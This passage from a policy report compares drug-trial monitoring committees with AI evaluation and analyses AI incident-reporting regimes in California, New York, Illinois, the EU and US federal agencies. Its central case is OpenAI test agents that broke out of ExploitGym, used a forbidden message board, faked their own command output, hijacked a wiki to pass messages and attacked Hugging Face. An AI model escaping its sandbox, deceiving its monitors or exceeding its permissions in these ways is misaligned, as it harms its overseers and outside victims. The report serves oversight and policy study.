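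The trial's academic leaders concluded that they could not finish it as planned with the first results public, and Orexigen and its partner Takeda agreed to stop in May 2015. As a result, patients and doctors did not get the answer the trial was meant to provide. The upper limit in the last row of the table, 1.34, is below the FDA's second hurdle of 1.4, but Nissen and colleagues do not claim that the drug passed. The design did not allow anyone to declare success on that measure before the planned end, because a sponsor could otherwise stop as soon as the figures looked good.

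Keeping results secret could also have misled patients after the leak. When the companies announced the end of the trial, they left out the less favourable results from the halfway point. The academic leaders published those results themselves, because people were taking the drug and mistakenly believed it protected their hearts.

Orexigen, the company with the most to gain from publishing the results, received them through the trial's design, not through a leak from the monitoring committee. The 2006 guidance suggests a safer method for sponsors that need information before a trial ends: they can send the committee written questions that it can answer with yes or no. The first hurdle was a yes-or-no question, and the statistician could have sent the supporting data straight to the FDA. A "yes" would have told Orexigen only that the estimated hazard ratio was no higher than about 1.31.

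### A committee contradicts the sponsor

On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective at preventing symptomatic disease, based on a trial of more than 32,000 people, mostly in the United States. The figure came from 141 cases recorded up to 17 February, but the trial's monitoring committee had seen later cases. That night the committee wrote to AstraZeneca and to federal agencies supporting the trial, including the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). According to press reports of the letter, the committee accused the company of choosing the most favourable data over the most recent, and put the vaccine's efficacy at between 69% and 74%. NIAID made the committee's concern public shortly after midnight.

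AstraZeneca replied that it had fixed the February cut-off in advance. Three days after its first announcement, it gave a new figure of 76%, based on 190 cases. The peer-reviewed paper, published that September, reported 74%.

AstraZeneca's defence is partly reasonable, because publishing a planned analysis is normally good practice. The correction was also too small to change many people's decisions about vaccination, and the public rebuke may have hurt confidence in a vaccine that several European countries had just suspended over rare blood clots. But outsiders could not have known that newer data existed, and without the committee they might have waited longer for the corrected figure.

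The committee could bypass the company because NIAID had organised the committee and the government had helped pay for the trial. Under the FDA's guidance, a committee that a company appoints for its own trial normally reports only to that company or to a steering group acting for it. In the LIGHT trial, the academic leaders had to issue their own press release.

### Using the model for AI tests

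The charter would be the easiest part to apply to AI. Before a test, a developer and a committee could agree on what would make them stop it or delay a release. When OpenAI's staff received the alert of 27 June 2026 about the ExploitGym agents, they had to judge mid-run whether it was serious enough to justify intervening. If a charter had listed unauthorised internet access as a reason to stop, they would have needed a good argument for continuing.

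A charter could also limit repeated safety tests. Suppose a developer reruns a test of dangerous capabilities with slightly different settings until the model scores below the limit for release. It is making the same mistake as a statistician who keeps checking trial data until a drug appears to work. The charter could fix the number of runs in advance and require the committee to see them all.

Sharing a recommendation without the raw data would be a useful way to inform people outside the company. A committee could read the transcript of a test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, then tell a regulator whether the model should be released, changed or delayed, without sharing the transcript. The regulator would have to trust the committee without seeing the evidence, possibly for a long time. In medicine, researchers can publish the full results when a trial ends, whereas some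 biosecurity transcripts may never be safe to publish.

Keeping results from an AI developer would be much harder than keeping them from a drug company. A drug company can stay blind because someone else holds the list of who took which treatment, but an AI developer usually runs its own tests on its own computers. A drug company also can't redesign a molecule halfway through a trial, whereas an AI developer can retrain a model or close a gap in a test environment, and its engineers need more than an instruction to stop if they are to find and fix what went wrong.

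Keeping the developer blind makes more sense for tests that an outside body runs. If the developer sees every question, it can train the model to pass that test without making it safer. The tester could share half the failures so engineers can fix the fault, then use the withheld half to check the fix.

LIGHT also had a single main outcome and a placebo group, while AI developers test for many kinds of behaviour at once and seldom have anything equivalent to a placebo. The FDA's guidance distinguishes two kinds of harm. When one case is enough to suggest that a drug caused the harm, as with some rare blood disorders, the sponsor's own safety staff can spot it. A committee is needed for harms such as heart attacks, which some patients would have suffered anyway, so only a comparison reveals the drug's effect. An AI agent breaking into another company's systems is the first kind of harm, because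 one case is enough. A committee would be better suited to an experiment in which some novices plan a laboratory task with an AI model and others use only a search engine.

Committees are also slow. Some meet only once a year, and the FDA notes that they may be of little use in a trial that finishes quickly. The agents at OpenAI compromised Hugging Face's systems within three days. An evaluator embedded in the company might notice such an attack in time, but a committee could only by luck. The FDA suggests building pauses into short trials so that the committee can review the data before more patients join. An AI developer could pause before giving agents access to the internet, and again before release.

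Finding committee members would also be difficult. If the FDA's draft rule on competitors applied to AI, anyone with a continuing financial tie to any frontier developer would be ineligible, which could exclude many of the people best able to read the transcripts. The FDA warns that defining independence too narrowly can rule out the most knowledgeable researchers.

A developer could also ignore the committee's advice. Drug sponsors can too, but they know the FDA will later decide whether to approve the drug and may read the committee's minutes. US developers need no such approval to release a model. An AI committee's charter would therefore have to name someone outside the company, such as a regulator, whom the committee could write to if the developer overruled it or publicly misdescribed the results.

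## AI incident reports to authorities that can punish

Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report the most serious AI incidents to a state agency. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027, and the EU's AI Act also requires incident reports. Under all four laws, reports go either to an authority that can punish the developer or to an office that may pass them to such an authority. In 1975, US pilots distrusted a similar arrangement for reporting safety incidents.

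### What the laws require

In the table below, the California column follows the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). The New York column draws on *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* and a bill tracker, PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The Illinois column draws on Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and a vendor's summary, Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*. The New York and Illinois summaries are weaker evidence than a statute. The EU column draws on the AI Act, TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* and, for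 some deadlines, the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show how they will comply with the Act. Dashes mark points these sources leave out.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | The European Commission's AI Office |
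| What developers report | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk assessments of internal use | The same | The same | Serious incidents and possible remedies |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay"; the code's limits include 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
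| Who else in government may see reports | Attorney General, Legislature, Governor, federal government, state agencies | Bodies to which the office passes them | — | National authorities, where appropriate |
| Public-records law | Exempt | Exempt | — | Article 78 of the Act requires confidentiality |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
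| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and, for some provisions, the receiving office | Attorney General | European Commission |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not the developer has released them. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

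1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

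A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

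Amendments to the bill limited some of the categories to actual harm and cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). New York and Illinois shortened California's deadline but kept essentially the same definition (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

### California's emergency office

A developer may find that one of its models has switched off part of its monitoring and hidden this, outside any test of deception. If the developer judges that this shows materially increased catastrophic risk, it has 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response. Cal OES takes reports through an online portal. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the portal as confidential and says members of the public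 can also use it to submit reports.

SB 53 requires the developer to report the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may correct the report later but does not have to. The office must review the report, but the law gives it no power to demand transcripts or order a repair. METR needed about 1,200 transcripts to work out what OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face, and a short statement would have revealed very little of it.

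Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries may be more useful than the incident reports, because they cover unreleased models and are due even if no one has been hurt. But the developer writes them, and they need only summarize its own assessments, so it can leave out an event it never assessed as a catastrophic risk. The office must restrict reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to see them.

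Each year the office must send the Legislature and the Governor anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. With so few developers, the office will struggle to give much detail without identifying one. SB 53 does not require it to publish anything about the risk summaries.

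Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, so custody and enforcement belong to different bodies, but SB 53 does not keep the reports from the attorney general. The law lets both the emergency office and the attorney general pass incident reports on to other parts of government, which implies that the attorney general can have them. Unlike the FAA's rules for pilots, SB 53 does not bar the attorney general from using a report against the developer that filed it. The public-records exemption prevents a journalist from obtaining a report through a records request, but SB 53 contains no privilege to stop a court from ordering a developer to produce its own copy.

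The legal risk of filing a report depends on what it contains. Having an incident does not violate SB 53, but the attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to report one, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own published safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them. A large developer can fairly safely report only that a model evaded monitoring. If it adds that staff had skipped a check the framework required, the report becomes evidence of a violation. The law therefore gives developers a reason to report promptly but say little about the cause, which is what other developers would most need to know.

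Under SB 53, a false statement about catastrophic risk is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. That should make it easier for developers to report an incident before they finish investigating it.

### Closer to the enforcer

New York's arrangement is closer to the one the FAA abandoned. Its new office will receive the reports, write rules and enforce some of the law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same four items for an incident report as California's law does, but PolicyRisk notes that the office can also require follow-up reports after an incident. The office could therefore learn more than California's, though developers would have more reason to be guarded in what they tell it.

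California's officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before sending a report elsewhere, while New York's can choose whether to consider them, according to IRMI. From 2028 New York's office will publish its own anonymised annual report, which must include any changes to the law that it recommends.

In Illinois, developers must send incident reports to the attorney general as well as to the emergency agency, so the state does not separate custody of the reports from enforcement. Illinois is also the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. According to Carahsoft, firms with no financial interest in the developer will conduct the audits annually from 1 January 2028, and the results will go to both the agency and the attorney general. An auditor who reads a developer's records might find an incident the developer never reported, just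 as weekly well reports revealed that some offshore equipment failures had gone unreported.

The EU's AI Office receives incident reports, investigates violations and can order changes. It is part of the European Commission, which imposes fines. The office could act on a report without persuading anyone else, which neither NASA nor California's emergency office can do.

### The Hugging Face breach under state law

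The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was an early test of these rules. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The first three categories clearly do not fit. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is a kind of conduct the law describes, but the attack injured nobody and no account puts the damage near $1 billion.

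The fourth category comes closer to applying. The agents used a message board they were not supposed to have, and some of them faked the output of their own commands. SB 53's exception for tests probably would not apply, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym tests hacking. OpenAI's lawyers could still have argued that the faked output, which was usually a small trial of the technique, did not show materially increased catastrophic risk. The law sets no threshold for a material increase, so a developer can interpret the term in its own favour.

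A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is sensible as a general rule, since a disaster agency does not need reports of stolen laptops. But if hundreds of agents can break out of a test and attack another company without triggering the law, the state will learn of the next such attack from the press too. Fischer and Presta write that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition, so the shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois may make little practical difference.

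California's annual report may also be hard to interpret. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. If the office reports zero incidents, readers will not know whether nothing happened, nothing qualified, or a developer failed to report. The working group whose advice the law credits (Bommasani and colleagues) wanted incident reports partly to show where regulators lacked the authority to deal with a harm, but reports can't show this if developers do not have to file them.

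Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes the breach would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but since the attack has called for a stronger SB 53.

A wider definition would have mattered most before the attack. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, well inside any of the deadlines. But its staff had noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet around 26 May. If California had treated that as a reportable near miss, a report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the attack, or by about 29 May under New York's deadline. The office might have done nothing with a short statement about a message board, but it would have had a dated record that OpenAI knew of the problem. If the office had warned other developers, they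 might have checked their own test environments.

### The EU inquiry

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about break-ins by their models before making them public, an official said in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission could not yet fine them because its powers over developers of general-purpose models began only on 2 August, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

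The AI Office considered OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has confirmed an inquiry into both OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies about their security, their use of outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of their models. A panel of scientific experts that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio is supporting the office.

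The date of the requests is uncertain. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August and describes the same subjects, but adds that the Commission has not named the recipients. In October, the press reported the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which may be the same ones. Under the Act, a request must state its legal basis and set a deadline, and an incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model.

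It is also unclear whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The attack on Hugging Face arguably caused none of these. The Commission's guidance also includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. OpenAI has signed the code of practice, which sets a five-day limit for reporting such breaches.

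Another obstacle is that the duty applies to models on the market, whereas OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an unreleased internal research model. A Commission official told the press that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree. California's law plainly covers unreleased models, but it requires more harm than the EU rules do before a developer must report.

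By October the Commission had found no violation and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still described OpenAI's duty to report as unclear.

### Does the inquiry discourage early reports?

In a speech to the expert panel in October, Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta. But the only companies she has confirmed as subjects of the inquiry, OpenAI and Anthropic, are the two that had briefed the Commission in July. A lawyer at another developer might conclude that it is safer to wait before reporting an incident. There are other possible explanations. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed several break-ins by then, and the Commission has not published a full list of the companies it questioned.

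An early report is also likely to be incomplete. OpenAI told the Commission about the breach weeks before it finished its own investigation. If an authority treats the gaps in a first notice as a failure to disclose, developers will finish their investigations before they report anything. The Commission could reduce this risk by saying publicly that it expects a brief first notice and a fuller account later, and by judging the company on the fuller account.

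Waiting to report also has drawbacks. After OpenAI discovered that an agent had broken into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it took a month to tell the government, which it did by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had even less to gain from silence, because the victim had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit.

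So developers will probably still report an attack that a victim can see, despite the inquiry. The inquiry is more likely to discourage reports of events that only the developer knows about, such as the message board in May. The risk is greatest where the law is unclear, because a company can receive a formal request for its records after reporting something it may not have had to report.

OpenAI has also filed an EU report on a German-language wiki that its agents took over and used to pass messages. Researchers had already exposed the episode, and Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known of it for weeks before the company commented. TNW reports that the Commission would not say when the report arrived. The AI Office can't judge whether a developer reported "without undue delay" unless it can establish both when the developer found out and when it reported. Commission spokesperson Thomas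 Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and have to be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

### GovAI's proposals

In September 2026 GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, proposed changes to the state laws and the EU rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* uses the Hugging Face breach as its main example. It argues that existing laws do not reliably ensure that developers report such incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that the rest of the industry learns from them.

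The brief would make near misses reportable and include incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would cover the message board in May and remove the EU's uncertainty about unreleased models. The limit would be hard to set, because "near miss" might describe thousands of failed attempts by agents to open a forbidden web page. US nuclear utilities relied on their institute to screen a similarly large number of reports. A workable rule might count only cases in which an agent got past a safeguard. The office receiving the reports would still need people who can tell serious cases from trivial ones.

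Experience in aviation and medicine also counts against compulsory reporting of near misses, because people in those fields withheld their mistakes from anyone who could punish them. A regulator can't easily catch a company that fails to report an event with no victim. GovAI's proposal therefore depends heavily on the safe harbour it suggests, or on audits that can find what a developer left out.

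Another recommendation is to specify which data developers must preserve. SB 53 requires them to keep the unredacted text of certain published documents for five years, but not the transcripts or logs of an incident. A preservation rule could require developers to keep a copy of the logs where the agents can't reach it, and a stored version of the model that an investigator could run. METR had neither at OpenAI. Preservation would be the easiest of the proposals to justify, because developers wouldn't have to show the data to anyone until there was a reason to investigate. It would still create a larger store of users' conversations and working attacks that someone could steal, so the law would need to specify when developers should delete them.

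GovAI would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. A legal duty could cover the safeguards and earlier warnings, which METR's terms with OpenAI left out, and stop the company from choosing the questions. Legislators would still have to decide who picks the investigators and who may cut material from their report. If the developer kept those powers, an investigation required by law could have many of the same gaps as METR's. Illinois's annual audits would not fill those gaps, because auditors arrive months later to check compliance, not to reconstruct an attack.

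GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company running it, which Hugging Face could not do on its own. After a report, GovAI wants developers to plan repairs, authorities to check that they are made, and someone to pass the lessons on to other developers. California's law requires none of this follow-up. Its annual aggregate report would reach other developers up to a year after an incident, when they might already have replaced the models involved.

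### Safe harbour for a company

GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours to encourage "candid, early reporting". In a simple version, an authority would promise not to fine a developer for an incident that the developer reported quickly and in full.

One objection is that such immunity suits an individual pilot better than a wealthy company. A pilot who strays into controlled airspace by mistake gains nothing from the mistake and could lose a career by admitting it. A developer may have made money from the decision that caused an incident, for instance by running a test without pausing to repair its monitoring. It also has lawyers and can absorb a fine. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is no more than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so such a company seems to have little need for immunity. A company could also report a fault it had no intention of fixing, to escape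 punishment if the fault later hurt someone.

However, wealth does not make a company more willing to report, and the authority needs the information whoever holds it. If only a few engineers know about a near miss, the government would almost certainly never have penalised it, so it loses little by offering to forgive it. The FAA also runs a separate programme for companies, in which an airline can avoid a civil penalty if it discloses its own inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation and agrees on a lasting repair. Kolt and colleagues likewise recommend protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, together with legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. They suggest that independent auditors could help to detect misreporting.

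The disagreement is largely about what the safe harbour covers. There is a good case for protecting near misses and the contents of an early report. The case is much weaker for incidents that hurt someone, because those tend to become known anyway and the victims may need the report to prove their claims. A trial of the safe harbour could waive state penalties for near misses but leave victims free to sue, and it could exclude a company that had already reported the same fault and not repaired it. The pilots' waiver has similar limits.

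An authority could make a more modest offer by promising not to use a report, without waiving penalties. Reynard considered this promise more important than the waiver in aviation. A pilot with only the promise could still be penalized, because a controller may have seen the violation on radar, but the promise could protect an AI developer almost as well as a waiver, since the authority often has no evidence except the company's own. The attorney general would need to remain free to subpoena the underlying logs. Otherwise, a developer could prevent the worst facts from being used against it by including them in a report.

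An authority's offer to waive a fine also matters more when the fine is large. Waiving $1 million would change few decisions at a large developer. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, so its offer would be worth much more. In the United States, developers probably have more to fear from lawsuits, publicity and other investigations than from the fine. California's attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI even though state officials said the breach fell outside SB 53's reporting rule. A safe harbour limited to SB 53 might not have protected the company from that investigation.

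One authority's promise not to punish a developer over its report would not bind the others. From January 2027, a developer may have to report the same incident in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, and California may forward its copy to the federal government. The developer's lawyers will write each report with the strictest of these authorities in mind. A state that wanted to test such a promise would therefore at least need other authorities to agree not to use the reports it forwards.

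## Voluntary AI incident reports to US federal agencies

Federal agencies also want AI incident reports, but for now reporting is mostly voluntary. On 16 October 2026, three agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and is not a regulator. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps government and business defend against cyberattacks. About a week earlier, a White House task force had told developers they must disclose incidents immediately.

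### What the agencies want to hear about

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a super intelligence (SI) control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by their operator. The limits can be implicit, and the incident can happen during development, testing or use. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a criminal hides an instruction in a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies regard the action as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of doing so.

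This definition covers much more than the state laws do. The message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026 would probably count as a full incident, because an agent was reaching the internet against the rules. A company could still argue that the action was not "significant", and the agencies leave each organisation to write its own severity scores for now. In its press release, NSA (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly, as actions "with real-world impacts". The definition covers incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but a lawyer who wanted to keep an internal event private might rely on the press release instead.

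The agencies could receive many reports if developers reported everything the definition covers. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer. Near misses would add to the number of reports.

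### The evidence and the report

The practices on evidence are quite specific. A law firm's summary in the National Law Review lists what a developer should preserve, to the extent an investigation needs it:

- the model's weights and intermediate versions saved during training
- the environment in which the agent was working
- network logs, and logs from the test environment
- actions and tool calls that a safeguard rejected
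- time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs from which an investigator could reconstruct the agent's actions and reasoning.

People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Two of these practices would have helped METR at OpenAI. METR had only a copy of the message board that agents could have altered, and it used a model involved in the attack to read the transcripts.

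The developer keeps all this evidence itself. It should first make any reports the law requires, including cyber incident reports to CISA. The agencies ask it to then share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC). These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which systems it compromised.

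The terms on which the two centres would hold the reports are much less clear. Neither the National Law Review nor The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions any rule on how long the centres may store a report, which other agencies may see it, or whether anyone will de-identify it. They also don't mention any promise to resist public-records requests or to keep the reports from enforcers. Lawyers advising developers would probably have pointed out such a promise if the agencies had made one. A pilot who reports to NASA can find answers to all these questions in regulations, an FAA circular and NASA's procedures.

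The National Law Review says the practices do not address privilege, and advises companies to consider running incident investigations under a lawyer's direction so that privilege may protect them. But most federal appeals courts hold that a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to the government can no longer withhold it from other legal opponents. A developer that followed its lawyers' advice would therefore tend to send the centres a short factual account and withhold its analysis of the causes, the part the agencies most want.

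It is also unclear what developers would get in return for reporting. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from a NIST workshop in May, distinguishes information sharing, a continuous exchange in several directions, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a government body. Under the October practices, developers are supposed to share lessons directly with evaluators and infrastructure providers. If CAISI also sent out de-identified warnings based on all the reports it received, developers would have a reason to contribute unrelated to penalties.

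### The White House demand

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other incidents, the task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. The task force called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to an Axios report cited in UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The report did not specify how the government would check compliance or what penalty a company would face.

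A task force cannot create a legal duty by issuing a statement, so TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, from Turkey's public broadcaster, goes too far in treating the demand as the start of compulsory accountability. Developers may comply anyway, because they want the government's business and would like to influence the rules it is considering.

Hoefer reports that at its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force put Emil Michael in charge of designing a process for developers to tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents. Michael is the under secretary for research and engineering at the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. Hoefer notes that the task force is also interested in jailbreaks (when a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules), which the October practices mostly do not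 cover.

Michael's department also buys AI, so if his process sent reports there, a developer would be describing its product's failures to a major customer. The department has a legitimate interest in knowing about them, and The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require big Pentagon AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours. But a procurement officer and a safety analyst would use the same report differently, and a developer would write it with the contract in mind.

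The government may soon replace the voluntary arrangement. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton described incident reporting as a central priority and cited the visa applications as a reason to consider making reports mandatory. The task force has until about 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation, to make recommendations. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, its vice chair, Scott Kupor, has discussed having independent auditors report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance and take enforcement action.

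Clayton wants "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies and also for the government to be "the cop on the beat". In aviation, both were possible because the reports went to NASA and enforcement stayed with the FAA. No equivalent rule stops Clayton's task force from reading the reports that NIST and the NSA have asked for. A developer deciding now whether to voluntarily report a near miss cannot know who will be allowed to read the report after February.

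### Three cyber laws

Congress has passed three laws to encourage companies to tell the government about cyberattacks. All three offer protections that the October practices seem to lack, but mainly for information sent through CISA or its parent, the Department of Homeland Security.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers "cyber threat indicators", meaning information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as an attack method or a software flaw. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. Sharing it with the government does not waive privilege, and the information is exempt from public-records laws. Regulators may not use it to take enforcement action over a company's lawful activities, but prosecutors may use it for certain serious crimes. The act also bars lawsuits over the sharing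 itself, but generally only if the company uses the Homeland Security system, so this protection would not cover a report sent straight to NIST or the NSA.

A developer would also need to check that the 2015 act is in force. Congress let it lapse on 30 September 2025, revived it that November, and extended it in early 2026 until 30 September 2026. The agencies published their practices about two weeks after that extension was due to end, so the act would protect new reports only if Congress had extended it again.

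The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects information that companies voluntarily give the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. A company must ask for the protection when it submits the information, and CISA then keeps it from the public. If the company submitted it in good faith, neither agencies nor private litigants may use it directly in a civil case without the company's written consent. Officials who leak it can go to prison, but criminal investigators and Congress can still obtain it. A report that an AI agent probed a water company's control systems would qualify fairly easily, while a report that an agent deceived its overseers in a laboratory would qualify only if the laboratory itself counted as critical infrastructure.

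The third law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, will require companies in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. These duties are not yet in force. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) says CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still under way on 11 November. Of the three laws, this one protects reports most strongly against lawsuits, because litigants may not obtain a report or use it as evidence. Regulators generally may not base enforcement on information they have only from the report. Congress extended these protections to voluntary reports to CISA. Other investigations can still use the underlying facts and original logs.

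### Does a model acting on its own count?

Neither the 2015 act nor the 2022 act requires a human attacker. The 2015 act defines a threat as an action that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security of an information system or its information. Under the 2022 act, a cyber incident must actually endanger a system or its information "without lawful authority". An agent that breaks into another company's servers meets both definitions, because its developer had no authority to give it access.

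An agent that misbehaves inside its developer's own network is harder to classify, because the developer gave it access. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal incident definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The October practices similarly distinguish control incidents, where an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where a system or its information is the target. They also quote a broader definition, which applies to federal agencies' own systems and includes violations of security policies. That definition would fit a misbehaving agent better, but the 2022 act does not use it.

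The table applies the definitions to several events. Lawyers could dispute some of the answers, and the fact that an event meets a definition would not by itself require anyone to report it.

| Event | SI control incident? | Threat under the 2015 act? | Cyber incident under the 2022 act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent uses a forbidden message board inside OpenAI | Probably | Probably | Doubtful |
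| Model sends a false tip through a police website | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Safeguard stops an agent just before it escapes | Near miss | Possibly | No |
| Agent obeys an attacker's hidden instruction and leaks files | Generally no | Yes | Yes |

The laws cover the break-in well, but its victim had already made it public. They are less suited to near misses and the false tip, where the government depends most on developers choosing to report. Even when an event qualifies under the 2015 act, an engineer's account of why staff let a test continue may not count as information needed to describe the threat.

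CISA's reporting form has a similar but smaller problem. Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026) describes the form's questions about incident type, which cover malicious software, deception, hacking and insiders. A model filing visa applications on the wrong website would not clearly fit any of these. NIST is considering separate guidance on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, and plans to examine how organisations share reports about AI. MeriTalk notes, however, that NIST's road map sets no deadlines.

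Without the cyber laws, NIST would have to rely on the public-records exemption for confidential commercial information. INPO's nuclear reports probably qualify for that exemption partly because the nuclear regulator promised to protect them. NIST could give developers a similar written promise. The NSA is in a stronger position because a 1959 law lets it withhold information about its activities. Neither rule would protect the developer's own copy in court.

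### NIST or the NSA

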